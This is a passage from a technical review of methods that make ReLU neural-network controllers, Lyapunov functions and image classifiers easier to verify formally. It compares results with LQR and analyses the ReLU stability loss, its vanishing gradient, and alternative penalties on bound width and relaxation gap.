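This limit doesn't apply to image classifiers, because each proof covers only a small box around one image. Suppose an image is a single pixel of brightness $x$, and a ReLU has input $x - 0.5$. In a box of radius 0.1 around a dark image with $x = 0.2$, the input stays between −0.4 and −0.2, so the ReLU is off. Around a bright image with $x = 0.8$, the input stays between 0.2 and 0.4, so the ReLU is on. The ReLU is stable in both proofs, but the classifier still treats dark and bright images differently. For a controller that reads $x$, the proof would have to cover the whole range from 0 to 1, where the same ReLU is unstable. A penalty like that of Xiao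 and colleagues can therefore make most ReLUs stable around each image and leave the classifier nonlinear, whereas every ReLU it makes stable in a controller brings the network closer to a linear one.

### What a linear controller gives up

The usual linear controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which treats the dynamics as linear near the goal and uses the gains that minimize a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands. Wu and colleagues compared LQR with jointly trained ReLU controllers on four simulated systems. The table gives the size of the certified region of attraction, averaged over several runs for joint training. The verified region is a box that extends the stated distance from the goal in each coordinate.

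| System | State variables | Box, joint training | Region of attraction, LQR | Region of attraction, joint training | Time, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12 | 14 | 61 | 8.1 s |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 3 | 1.02 | 8 | 9.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | none | 0.021 | 0.9 h |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1 | none | 0.011 | 13 h |

The LQR boxes were also smaller, at 5.8 for the pendulum and 0.7 for the vehicle. For the cart-pole, the solver found a counterexample to LQR in a box of 0.16 and reached its two-hour limit on a box of 0.15.

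These figures probably overstate what the ReLUs contribute. Wu and colleagues checked LQR in continuous time, with a different kind of Lyapunov function and a different solver, so the controller accounts for only part of the gap. Joint training also certified very little on the harder systems, and the cart-pole's region of attraction is about 0.1% of the volume of its box.

### Bends at the input limits

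A controller that uses its motors' full power has to bend at their limits, because its output rises until it reaches a limit and is constant beyond it. A controller for the pendulum cannot avoid these bends. The box extends to 12 in both coordinates and the torque limit is 6 newton-metres, so a linear controller with gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ on the angle and angular velocity stays within the limit everywhere only if $12(|k_1| + |k_2|) \le 6$. Its gain on the angle can then be at most 0.5. But near the upright position, the torque from gravity grows by about 0.736 newton-metres per radian of tilt, and a controller with a smaller gain cannot hold the pendulum up.

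The LQR gains that Wu and colleagues computed for this pendulum are about 1.98 and 0.98. With these gains, the command would exceed the limit in roughly three quarters of the box. A clamp keeps the command within the limits using two ReLUs, one for each limit. A controller network could instead learn to flatten its output just before the limits, which would make the clamp's ReLUs stable, but some of the network's own neurons would then have to switch there.

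### Bends at the goal

The Lyapunov function must bend at the goal to be positive on both sides of it. In the plane, a bend along a single line is not enough. For example, $V(x) = |x_1|$ bends along the line $x_1 = 0$, but it is zero at every point of that line, not only at the goal.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the goal must be a vertex of the linear pieces of $V$, a corner where several of them meet. The paper is about continuous-time systems, but this rule follows from positivity alone, so it also holds in discrete time. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, and fewer than $n$ hyperplanes through the goal in an $n$-dimensional state space always have a line in common. Along that line $V$ would be linear near the goal, so it couldn't be positive on both sides. At least $n$ neurons must therefore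 switch at the goal, and the same is true of deeper networks. This minimum is 2 for the pendulum and 12 for the 3D quadrotor. The 1-norm term of Dai and colleagues already supplies this many bends, so positivity doesn't require any neurons in the Lyapunov network to switch.

The decrease condition can require more switching ReLUs than the minimum when the closed loop spirals into the goal. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the goal and shrinks it to 90% of its length. The system converges, but $V(x) = |x_1| + |x_2|$ rises from 1 to about 1.27 when the state moves from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, 0.64)$. No other 1-norm $|Rx|_1$ works for this system if $R$ has only two rows. Adding $(|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|)/\sqrt{2}$ to $V$ makes its level sets regular octagons, which a 45-degree rotation leaves unchanged. $V$ then falls by exactly 10% per step, but it has four bends at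 the goal instead of two.

### Splitting the verified region

A neuron that switches within the verified region can be stable in each part once the region is split. If the neuron's input is $\theta$, splitting at $\theta = 0$ leaves it off in one part and on in the other. Neither part then needs a binary variable for the neuron, and the controller still bends at $\theta = 0$. Image classifiers have this advantage from the start.

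Cuts rarely line up so well with the switching lines, and a neuron remains unstable in any cell that its line crosses. On a 10-by-10 grid, a straight line crosses at most 19 of the 100 cells. If a network has twenty first-layer neurons that each switch along one line, the average cell contains at most 3.8 unstable neurons. With four unstable neurons in every cell, the worst case is $100 \times 2^4 = 1{,}600$ leaves, compared with about a million for the undivided box. Real lines are less evenly spread, particularly around the goal, where all the bends that positivity requires meet.

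The number of programs, however, grows exponentially with the number of coordinates cut. Ten intervals in each of the 3D quadrotor's 12 coordinates would give a trillion cells. Wu and colleagues cut only some of the coordinates, chosen to suit the nonlinear parts of the dynamics. They cut only the angle for the pendulum, two of the four coordinates for the cart-pole (about 400 cells), and four of the six for the planar drone (512 cells). They made these cuts to get tighter linear bounds on the dynamics, and their encoding does not take full advantage of them. It gives every ReLU in a program the same bounds, $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the largest magnitude that interval bound propagation returns, so no ReLU counts as stable, although the solver's own preprocessing may still identify some that are. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same cells for the pendulum and the vehicle, but with separate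 bounds for each neuron. They do not report how many binary variables this saves.

Wu and colleagues limit the extra work by following a first full check with checks of only the cells that returned counterexamples. Once none of those cells fails, they repeat the full check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli save time by solving their cells in parallel on 14 workers. After training, they also enlarge the verified region without changing the networks, by checking one ring of cells after another around it. For pendulum controllers with a plain ReLU Lyapunov function, this increased the average certified area from 40 to 194 and took about 115 seconds.

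Yarbrough and colleagues split the region along all the switching lines of the Lyapunov network $V$, so $V$ is affine on each piece and no binary variables remain. To check positivity, they only need to evaluate $V$ at the corners of each piece, because an affine function reaches its minimum at a corner. They then bound the dynamics on each piece to check that $V$ decreases. In one of their examples, a Lyapunov network with eight neurons divides the plane into 16 pieces. Eight lines through a single point also make 16 pieces, whereas eight lines in general position make 37, so having many switching lines meet at the goal can keep the number of pieces down.

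Checking positivity is still hard. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The check takes only polynomial time if the corners are given, so the hard part is finding the pieces. Their method also assumes a smooth closed loop, which generally rules out a ReLU controller.

### Ten neurons for a quadrotor

Since a controller needs some switches but perhaps not many, a designer can start with a small network. Dai and colleagues' controller for the 2D quadrotor, a drone that moves in a vertical plane, has hidden layers of six and four neurons. They compared it with LQR in 10,000 simulations with the true equations of motion, starting from random states in a box slightly larger than the verified region. Both controllers reached the goal in 8,078 simulations, only the neural network did in 1,918, and neither did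 in the remaining 4.

The ten neurons may not account for the whole result. Dai and colleagues suggest two reasons for it: the network is nonlinear, and its training takes the thrust limits into account while LQR ignores them. In some of the starting states, which they examined more closely, LQR failed where it demanded more thrust than the limits allowed, and raising the limits let it stabilize many of those states. Testing a linear controller trained together with the clamp would separate the two effects, but they did not do this. If that controller did nearly as well as the network, the task would need almost no switching beyond the four ReLUs in the clamp.

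Their pendulum controller is even smaller, with two layers of two neurons. In simulation it swung the pendulum up and balanced it from every starting state they tried, including some outside the verified region. Even with small networks, joint training for the 2D quadrotor took up to 20 minutes on a small box and a whole day on the larger one.

How small a controller can be also depends on the kind of proof. Schwan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to imitate a model predictive controller for a double integrator, a simple system with two state variables and one command. An earlier test accepts a network if its commands never differ from the original controller's by more than a threshold. The threshold for guaranteeing convergence to a neighbourhood of the goal was 0.167, which only large enough networks met. Guaranteeing exponential convergence to the goal itself required a threshold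 of 0.001, which no network met. Schwan and colleagues' direct Lyapunov check succeeded even for networks with very few layers and neurons. Some networks with a single layer of 8 to 12 neurons failed it, and the researchers attribute these failures to chance in training.

The power converter gave a similar result. A controller passed the direct check even though its commands differed from the original's by as much as 0.24. The imitation proof allowed a difference of only 0.1, and the network that met this limit had 100 neurons. The comparison is imperfect because the two cases used different original controllers, and the network that passed the direct check solves a small optimization problem in place of one hidden layer. Still, an imitation proof favours wide networks because it requires accuracy everywhere, while a Lyapunov check requires only that the closed loop be stable.

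### Small Lyapunov functions

It is better to cut neurons from the Lyapunov network than from the controller, because the decrease program contains two copies of the Lyapunov network. Systems with two state variables may not need a Lyapunov network at all. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained the same type of controller with several Lyapunov functions. The controller has 177 parameters, which would fit two layers of 11 neurons or three layers of 8. The table compares a plain ReLU network with 321 parameters, a PLNet with 342 (its value always lies between two quadratic functions of the state), and a fixed quadratic function with no neurons. The areas are those of the certified regions of attraction before any expansion, and the times cover training the Lyapunov function, joint training and its checks. All figures are averages over five runs.

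| Lyapunov function | Pendulum, area | Pendulum, time | Vehicle, area | Vehicle, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 40.1 | 101 s | 9.8 | 92 s |
| PLNet | 132.3 | 94 s | 13.6 | 107 s |
| Quadratic | 60.5 | 11 s | 12.1 | 11 s |

On both systems, the quadratic function certified a larger area than the plain ReLU network in about a ninth of the time, even though it gives the solver a nonconvex quadratic objective. The plain network's neurons therefore added binary variables without enlarging the certified region. The PLNet certified more than the quadratic function, particularly for the pendulum, so a flexible Lyapunov function with the right structure can be worth the extra computation. Both systems have only two state variables, and a quadratic function may do worse on larger systems.

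The neuron count does not determine the training time either. Wang and colleagues build $V$ from units that each increase in one direction. With these units alone, $V$ needs at least $n + 1$ directions to be positive all around the goal, where $n$ is the number of state variables. For the cart-pole they used seven directions with four linear pieces each, or about 28 ReLUs. Joint training was still faster than with the plain Lyapunov network of 20 hidden neurons.

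### When the dynamics network is too small

Making the dynamics network small can weaken the guarantee. For the 3D quadrotor, Dai and colleagues could use only two layers of ten neurons because of the solver's limits. The network's mean squared error was about $10^{-4}$, compared with about $10^{-6}$ in their other examples. Because of this error, the Lyapunov function could rise on the true dynamics.

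Dai and colleagues point out that LQR has the same weakness, since its quadratic Lyapunov function is valid for the linearized dynamics but can rise on the true ones. The comparison is fair, but it makes the result less impressive, because training the neural controller took three days, while LQR needs only a short matrix calculation.

Wu and colleagues, and also Ledesma Martin and Pauli, avoid this problem by putting linear bounds on the true dynamics, so the proof covers the actual equations of motion. These bounds also need no binary variables, but they are tight only on small cells, so they require more cells.

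### Width and depth

For a fixed number of neurons, the designer must also choose between a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one. Schwan and colleagues prefer deep networks, but they measured solve times on networks not tuned for accuracy. Their experiment does not show that a deep controller is faster to verify than a shallow one that performs equally well.

Interval bound propagation works better on shallow networks, since its bounds are exact only in the first layer. In deeper layers they can widen even if the network does not stretch its inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, each plus a constant that keeps its ReLU on. If the second layer applies the same weights, it recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$, apart from constants. Interval arithmetic gives ranges of radius $\sqrt{2}$ after the first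 layer and 2 after the second, where the true radius is 1.

Width also contributes to this. A layer of $m$ neurons that only rotates its $m$ inputs, with weights of equal size, can widen the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. One such layer of 16 neurons can widen them by a factor of 4, and so can two layers of 4, with half as many neurons in total. Trained weights will behave differently, and ReLUs narrow the intervals by cutting off negative values, but the factors still multiply from layer to layer.

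Depth is worth this drawback when a function needs many linear pieces. The stabilizing controllers above seem to need few, which suggests using one or two narrow layers. This suggestion is untested, because none of these papers compares both solve times and certified regions for controllers of different widths and depths trained jointly with a Lyapunov function.

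## The ReLU stability loss

Xiao and colleagues trained their image classifiers with a penalty called the ReLU stability loss, or RS loss. It works well for classifiers because the bounds around a single image are narrow. Most controllers need bounds over a wider region, where the gradient of the RS loss can vanish and the penalty then has no effect on training.

### From signs to a smooth penalty

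Since the bounds $l$ and $u$ of a stable ReLU have the same sign, the obvious penalty is $-\text{sign}(u)\cdot\text{sign}(l)$, which is −1 for a stable ReLU and 1 for an unstable one. But gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and this function is flat except where it jumps. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve:

$$\text{RS} = -\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so RS is close to −1 when $u\,l$ is large and positive, and close to 1 when $u\,l$ is large and negative. Because of the 1 inside the tanh, the curve is steepest at $u\,l = -1$, where a ReLU is still slightly unstable. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a chosen weight times the sum of RS over all the ReLUs.

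Interval bound propagation gives bounds of the form $l = \hat m - \hat r$ and $u = \hat m + \hat r$, so $u\,l = \hat m^2 - \hat r^2$. Training can therefore lower the loss either by moving the centre $\hat m$ away from zero or by reducing the radius $\hat r$. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{RS}}{\partial \hat m} = -2\hat m\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(1+u\,l)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{RS}}{\partial \hat r} = 2\hat r\,\big(1 - \tanh^2(1+u\,l)\big).$$

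Gradient descent moves $\hat m$ away from zero, which pushes each neuron's range towards the side of zero where most of it already lies.

For example, the neuron with input $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ has bounds of −0.5 and 5.5 on the box from −1 to 1, so $u\,l = -2.75$ and the loss is 0.94. The factor $1 - \tanh^2(1+u\,l)$ is 0.11, and the derivative with respect to the neuron's constant is −0.57. Gradient descent therefore raises the constant towards 3, where the neuron becomes stable.

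But a lower loss doesn't always mean fewer unstable ReLUs. If training multiplies this neuron's weights and constant by 0.1 and the weights applied to its output by 10, the network computes the same function. The product $u\,l$ shrinks from −2.75 to −0.0275 and the loss drops from 0.94 to −0.75, but the neuron is still unstable. A penalty on the size of the weights, which Xiao and colleagues also used, discourages this rescaling because it makes the next layer's weights larger.

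### Tighter bounds during training

The loss needs new bounds at every training step, so solving linear programs to get them would be too slow. Interval bound propagation is fast enough but gives loose bounds, so Xiao and colleagues developed an improved version that cancels shared terms wherever the neurons in between are always on.

Their example adds two ReLUs with inputs $z + 2$ and $-z + 2$, where $z$ is between 0 and 1. Plain interval arithmetic gives ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2 for the ReLUs, so 3 to 5 for the sum. But neither ReLU ever turns off, so both act as the identity, and the sum is $(z + 2) + (-z + 2) = 4$ for every $z$. Improved interval arithmetic gets this result by multiplying the weights of consecutive layers for neurons that are always on, then applying the bounds of the earlier layer. For all other neurons it uses the plain intervals.

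An unstable neuron therefore prevents the cancellation. For the difference between two ReLUs with inputs $2x_1 - x_2 + 3.5$ and $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$, the improved version still gives the loose bounds of −5 and 6.5, because the second ReLU is unstable. If training raises the second constant to 3.2, both ReLUs are always on, and the improved version gives a difference of exactly 0.3. Each ReLU that the loss turns permanently on can tighten the bounds in later layers and make more ReLUs stable there.

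Xiao and colleagues measured how much each method overcounts unstable ReLUs in classifiers for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each proof covers the box of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a perturbation size $\varepsilon$, with black as 0 and white as 1. Neither method overcounted by more than 2% in the first two layers. The table shows the average counts in the third layer, which has 100 neurons. The verifier's own counts come from tighter bounds, which it computes by solving linear programs.

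| Network | Verifier | Improved intervals | Plain intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$, without RS loss | 31.7 | 43.4 (+37%) | 70.0 (+121%) |
| $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with RS loss | 14.7 | 19.0 (+29%) | 33.5 (+128%) |
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$, without RS loss | 40.7 | 46.0 (+13%) | 48.3 (+18%) |
| $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with RS loss | 28.6 | 31.2 (+9%) | 32.1 (+12%) |

Overcounting is safe in that the loss penalizes every ReLU that is truly unstable, but it also penalizes some that are already stable, which restricts the network for no benefit. The improved version needs more memory, so Xiao and colleagues had to cut the number of images per training step from 128 to 16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

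### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used networks with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, or about 4,800 ReLUs for MNIST and 6,200 for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues trained each network on images altered to fool it, then ran a mixed-integer program for each of the 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The networks in each comparison differed only in the RS loss. All of them already used weight penalties and pruning, so the speedups are in addition to any from those methods.

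The arrows in the table point from the network without RS loss to the network with it. Provable accuracy is the share of test images for which the solver proved, within the time limit, that the network answers correctly under every allowed perturbation.

| Classifier | Unstable ReLUs | Solve time | Speedup | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 13 | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.58 → 94.33% |
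| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 8.3 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
| MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 4.2 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 1.6 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 3.7 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

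On MNIST, the RS loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a weight about four times larger cut the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without the RS loss. This made solving 65 times faster and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

These speedups exclude the time the verifier spends computing bounds and building each program. Including it, the average time for MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ falls from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a speedup of about 3 rather than 13. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the total speedup is only 1.3. A stability penalty therefore helps most when solving takes much longer than building, which is likely in the hardest Lyapunov checks.

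RS loss reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, test accuracy fell by ten points while provable accuracy nearly tripled. The increase in provable accuracy does not show that the network became more robust. Without RS loss, the solver ran out of time on many images, so the true share of robust images could be between 7.09% and about 31%. With RS loss, it can't exceed 22.74%, because the solver found successful attacks on the rest. The loss made robustness easier to prove but may well have reduced it. A similar penalty on a controller could enlarge the certified region of attraction while shrinking the true one.

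A network with fewer unstable ReLUs is not always faster to verify. The CIFAR-10 network with 54 unstable ReLUs took 22 seconds per image, while an MNIST network with 101 took half a second. Xiao and colleagues found that the total number of variables also matters. Some programs were slow to solve despite having few binary variables, and they could not identify why.

The loss's effectiveness also depended on the quality of the bounds. When the MNIST networks were trained with plain intervals instead, the loss still worked at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with 158 unstable ReLUs and a solve time of 0.96 seconds. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the network had 217 unstable ReLUs, more than the 198 without RS loss, and solving was only 10% faster.

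### When the gradient vanishes

Every derivative of the loss contains the factor $1 - \tanh^2(1 + u\,l)$. When $u\,l$ is very negative, tanh is close to −1 and this factor is close to zero, so the loss has the least effect on the neurons furthest from stability.

The table shows how quickly this happens for the neuron with input $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ as the box around zero grows.

| Box, each coordinate | Bounds | $u\,l$ | Factor |
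|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −0.5 and 5.5 | −2.75 | 0.11 |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −2 and 7 | −14 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| −2 to 2 | −3.5 and 8.5 | −29.75 | $4 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| −10 to 10 | −27.5 and 32.5 | −893.75 | about $10^{-775}$ |

On the box ten times as wide as the original, the factor is too small for a computer to represent. Doubling the original box's width is enough to reduce it to nearly zero. In single precision, the usual number format for training, tanh rounds to exactly −1 once $u\,l$ falls below about −10, and the gradient is then zero however heavily the loss is weighted. This happens, for example, to a neuron with bounds of −3.2 and 3.2. Deeper layers are more likely to have this problem because interval bounds usually widen from layer to layer.

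Tsay tested RS loss on surrogate models, where the bounds have to hold over the whole input domain, as they do for a controller. One set of networks, with three layers of 25 neurons, approximated the Himmelblau function, a standard test function with two inputs and four equal minima. The task was to find the network's lowest output. Without a penalty, all 75 neurons were unstable and solving took 244 seconds. With RS loss at a weight of 0.001, 73.7 neurons were unstable on average and solving took 276 seconds. Raising the weight to 0.01 lowered the count only to 72.5 and did not make solving faster.

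The loss did better on two other functions. At the heaviest weight, the count for the two-input Peaks function fell from 74.9 to 62.5 and the solve time from 117 to 32 seconds. On the five-input Ackley function, with three layers of 50 neurons, the count fell from 149.6 to 119.8 and the time from 1,364 to 221 seconds. But most of the five-layer networks still reached the 1,800-second limit. Tsay then left RS loss out of a larger study of where to build facilities because it had rarely made the programs tractable.

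Tsay suspects a weak gradient signal, which fits the calculation above, but did not measure the gradients. The weights on RS loss may also have been too small. RS loss hardly changed the average test error on the two-input functions, so it could probably have been weighted more heavily. A larger weight might help the neurons with a small gradient, but not those whose gradient rounds to zero.

The vanishing gradient may also explain a poor result for image classifiers. In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained MNIST networks with RS loss at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In their smallest network, 68% of ReLUs were stable when verified at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but only 2.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They attribute the weakness of RS loss to bounds that shift when the perturbation size changes, but that can't be the whole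 explanation, because the worst result came at the size they had trained for. Xiao and colleagues had far fewer unstable ReLUs at the same $\varepsilon$, possibly because their weight penalties and pruning kept the bounds narrow.

The loss can work over a whole operating range if that range is narrow enough. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) trained networks that read the bids in an auction and decide who wins each item and what each bidder pays. A mixed-integer program then found the most a bidder could gain by lying, over every bid from 0 to 1 on each of two items. The networks had one or two layers of 128 neurons.

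With one bidder, RS loss cut the average solve time from 25.6 to 7.2 seconds, while revenue fell from 0.593 to 0.569. With two bidders, the time to check the first bidder fell from 13.9 to 5.8 seconds and revenue fell from 0.876 to 0.874. The lower revenue in the one-bidder auction may not be a drawback, because the gain from lying also fell, from 0.019 to 0.004, and the best possible revenue when lying gains nothing is 0.55. The size of the effect is uncertain, because solve times varied greatly between auctions and Curry and colleagues did not count unstable neurons. Of the successful tests, this one is closest to a controller, because it has two inputs and a box that covers every permitted input. However, the box is only 1 wide, while a pendulum controller may have to cover angles and angular velocities from −12 to 12.

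### Possible remedies

One way to keep the gradient alive is to divide $u\,l$ by $\hat r^2$, so that the width of the bounds no longer matters by itself. Since $u\,l = \hat m^2 - \hat r^2$, the loss becomes

$$-\tanh\!\left(1 + \frac{u\,l}{\hat r^2}\right) = -\tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat m^2}{\hat r^2}\right),$$

and a ReLU is stable when the ratio $|\hat m|/\hat r$ is at least 1. For the example neuron, the derivative with respect to the constant is −0.36 on the original box and −0.0056 on the box ten times as wide. The second is small but usable. Rescaling also removes the shortcut of shrinking a neuron's weights and enlarging those of the next layer. Nobody appears to have tested this version. It also can't change the fact that the neuron's constant would have to rise from 2.5 to 30 to make it stable on the wide box with the same weights, which could alter the controller a great deal.

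A related penalty did work for image classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, penalize each training image that lies too close to the edge of its linear piece. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest edge and $\gamma$ is the distance they aim for, the penalty is

$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\gamma}\right),$$

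plus a similar term for the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. The edges are the places where a ReLU switches, so pushing them away makes ReLUs stable around the image. In the first layer, $|\hat m|/\hat r$ is exactly the distance from the centre of the box to the neuron's switching line, divided by the box's half-width. Croce and colleagues thus penalize almost the same ratio, but their penalty has a constant slope in $d$ until $d$ reaches $\gamma$, so it does not fade for the neurons that most need to change.

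On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they could not rule out an error for 3.6% of images, compared with 5.7% for Xiao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the figures were about equal, at 54.2% and 54.1%, but their network made fewer errors on unaltered images (35.4% against 38.9%). The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they accepted a proof from either of two verifiers and tested only 1,000 images. For a controller, the training states fill the verified region, so every switching line inside the region is close to some training state. The penalty could then disappear only if the controller were linear.

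Another option is to start training on a small region and enlarge it in stages. The example neuron becomes unstable when the box's half-width passes 0.83, where the factor is still 0.42, so the loss can correct the neuron before the gradient vanishes. The steps would have to be small, since the factor falls to $2 \times 10^{-11}$ at a half-width of 1.5. Staged growth is untested as a remedy for the vanishing gradient. Xiao and colleagues increased the perturbation size gradually, but they did so to help training converge and never compared it with a fixed size. On CIFAR-10 they added RS loss only in the last 20% of training, after the increase had ended.

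If the verifier splits the verified region into cells, the designer could compute the loss separately on each cell, so that a neuron could be on in one and off in another without penalty. This too is untested. Finally, training could start with another penalty that narrows the bounds, then switch to RS loss. Tsay's penalties on the bounds are obvious candidates because they keep a usable gradient on wide boxes.

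### Training for stability without bounds

For each training image, Liu and colleagues search for a second image within the allowed perturbation that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible. They then train the network to reduce that difference, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of neuron inputs in each layer. A cosine near 1 means that the inputs are nearly proportional, so few of them can have changed sign. The method uses no bounds and never computes $u\,l$, so wide bounds cannot flatten its gradient.

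The table gives the results for their smallest MNIST network, trained and verified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with a verification limit of 120 seconds per image. The verifier used branch and bound on propagated linear bounds rather than a standard mixed-integer solver.

| Training | Stable ReLUs | Images verified | Average time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS loss | 2.4% | 7.0% | 94.3 s | 98.9% |
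| Consistency | 47.8% | 60.1% | 47.8 s | 98.8% |
| Both | 71.5% | 79.4% | 8.1 s | 95.4% |

Consistency training did far better than RS loss and barely reduced accuracy. Combining the two verified the most images but reduced accuracy by 3.5 points. RS loss achieved little alone but helped a lot in the combination, which suggests that consistency training narrows the bounds enough for RS loss to regain its gradient. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

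In a controller, the method could compare pairs of states from the verified region. Two weaknesses might matter more there than in a classifier. First, the cosine depends mostly on the neurons with the largest inputs, but the neurons that switch are often those with inputs near zero. Second, comparing two states only shows whether a neuron differs between them, so it can still switch elsewhere in the region. The second weakness affects only speed, because the verifier computes its own bounds before it drops any binary variable.

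In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues use a more direct method called bias shaping, which stabilizes unstable neurons during training by changing their biases. This doesn't depend on the slope of a tanh, so it could also act on neurons with very wide bounds. But those neurons would need a large change, and the rest of the network would have to compensate for it.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) raises the more general objection that all of these methods change the network, so the proof does not apply to the original one. This matters to someone who has to verify a finished controller. Joint training has no finished controller to preserve, and the verifier checks the networks that training produces.

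## Penalties on bound width, distance to stability and relaxation gap

RS loss stops working on wide boxes because its gradient vanishes there. Tsay proposes three penalties that keep a usable gradient however wide the bounds are. They were designed for surrogate models, which approximate a function over one fixed box. This setting resembles a Lyapunov check more than image classification does. The width penalty narrows each neuron's bounds, the distance penalty moves each neuron towards stability, and the gap penalty reduces the relaxation gap directly. Training adds one or more of these penalties to the ordinary loss, each multiplied by a chosen weight.

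### Bound width

The width penalty is the mean width of the pre-activation bounds over all $N$ hidden neurons:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum (u - l).$$

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1, the neuron with input $2x_1 - x_2 + 2.5$ has bounds of −0.5 and 5.5, so its width is 6. The width is twice the sum of the absolute values of the weights and does not depend on the constant, so gradient descent on the width shrinks the weights. If the constant stays at 2.5, the neuron becomes stable once that sum falls from 3 to 2.5. On a box ten times as wide, the derivative of the width with respect to each weight is ten times as large.

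Widths build up from layer to layer. If the vector $D$ holds the widths of the previous layer's outputs, the widths of the next layer's ReLU inputs are $|W|D$. The ReLU's output width is $u - l$ for a neuron that is always on, $u$ for an unstable neuron and 0 for one that is always off. Automatic differentiation through this recursion gives the penalty's gradient, so wide bounds in the last layer also affect the weights of every earlier layer. Each training step needs one extra pass through the network.

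Because of the recursion, a penalty on the next layer's widths also affects the constants in this layer. The example neuron adds 5.5 to the width of a next-layer neuron that receives its output with a weight of 1. Raising the example neuron's constant to 3 would increase this contribution to 6, while lowering the constant to −3 would reduce it to zero. The penalty therefore pushes the example neuron towards being off, although it is on in 63/64 of the box.

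### Distance to stability

The distance penalty measures how far the nearer bound is from zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unstable}} \min(-l,\, u).$$

Stable neurons contribute nothing to the penalty. The example neuron contributes $\min(0.5, 5.5) = 0.5$, the amount its constant would have to rise to make it stable. Apart from the factor $1/N$, the gradient is $-\partial l/\partial\theta$ if $l$ is the bound nearer zero and $\partial u/\partial\theta$ if $u$ is, where $\theta$ is any weight or constant. For the example neuron, the derivative with respect to the constant is −1, so gradient descent raises the constant. It also shrinks the weights. On the box ten times as wide, the distance is 27.5 and the derivative is still −1. Computing the penalty again takes one pass of interval arithmetic per training step.

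The penalty also tightens the LP relaxation. An unstable ReLU's largest relaxation error is $-lu/(u-l)$, which is always between half its distance to stability, $\min(-l, u)$, and the full distance. For the example neuron, the error is 0.46 and the distance is 0.5. A neuron that is almost stable still needs a binary variable, but the solver will rarely have to branch on it.

Like RS loss, both penalties fall when training shrinks a neuron's weights and constant and enlarges the next layer's weights to compensate. This rescaling doesn't change the number of binary variables or the relaxation gap. Neither penalty includes the output layer, so that layer's weights could compensate for all of the shrinking.

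### The relaxation gap

The gap penalty cannot be lowered by rescaling, because it measures looseness at the network's output. Fix the input at a training point $x_i$, and let $\hat f(x_i)$ be the highest output that the LP relaxation allows there. The gap is

$$g(x_i) = \hat f(x_i) - f(x_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the true output. For a minimization problem, the gap is the true output minus the lowest one allowed. The penalty averages the gap over a few training points in each batch, and Tsay found that a single point can be enough.

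Suppose the example neuron's output is also the network's output. At the centre of the box the true output is 2.5, but the relaxation allows values up to $5.5 \times 3/6 = 2.75$, so the gap is 0.25.

To differentiate $\hat f$, Tsay uses the dual variables that a linear programming solver returns along with its solution. A constraint's dual variable is the rate at which the optimum changes when the constant in that constraint changes. If $\nu_j$ is the dual variable of the equation that defines the input of neuron $j$, then

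$$\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial b_j} = \nu_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial W_{jk}} = \nu_j\, h_k,$$

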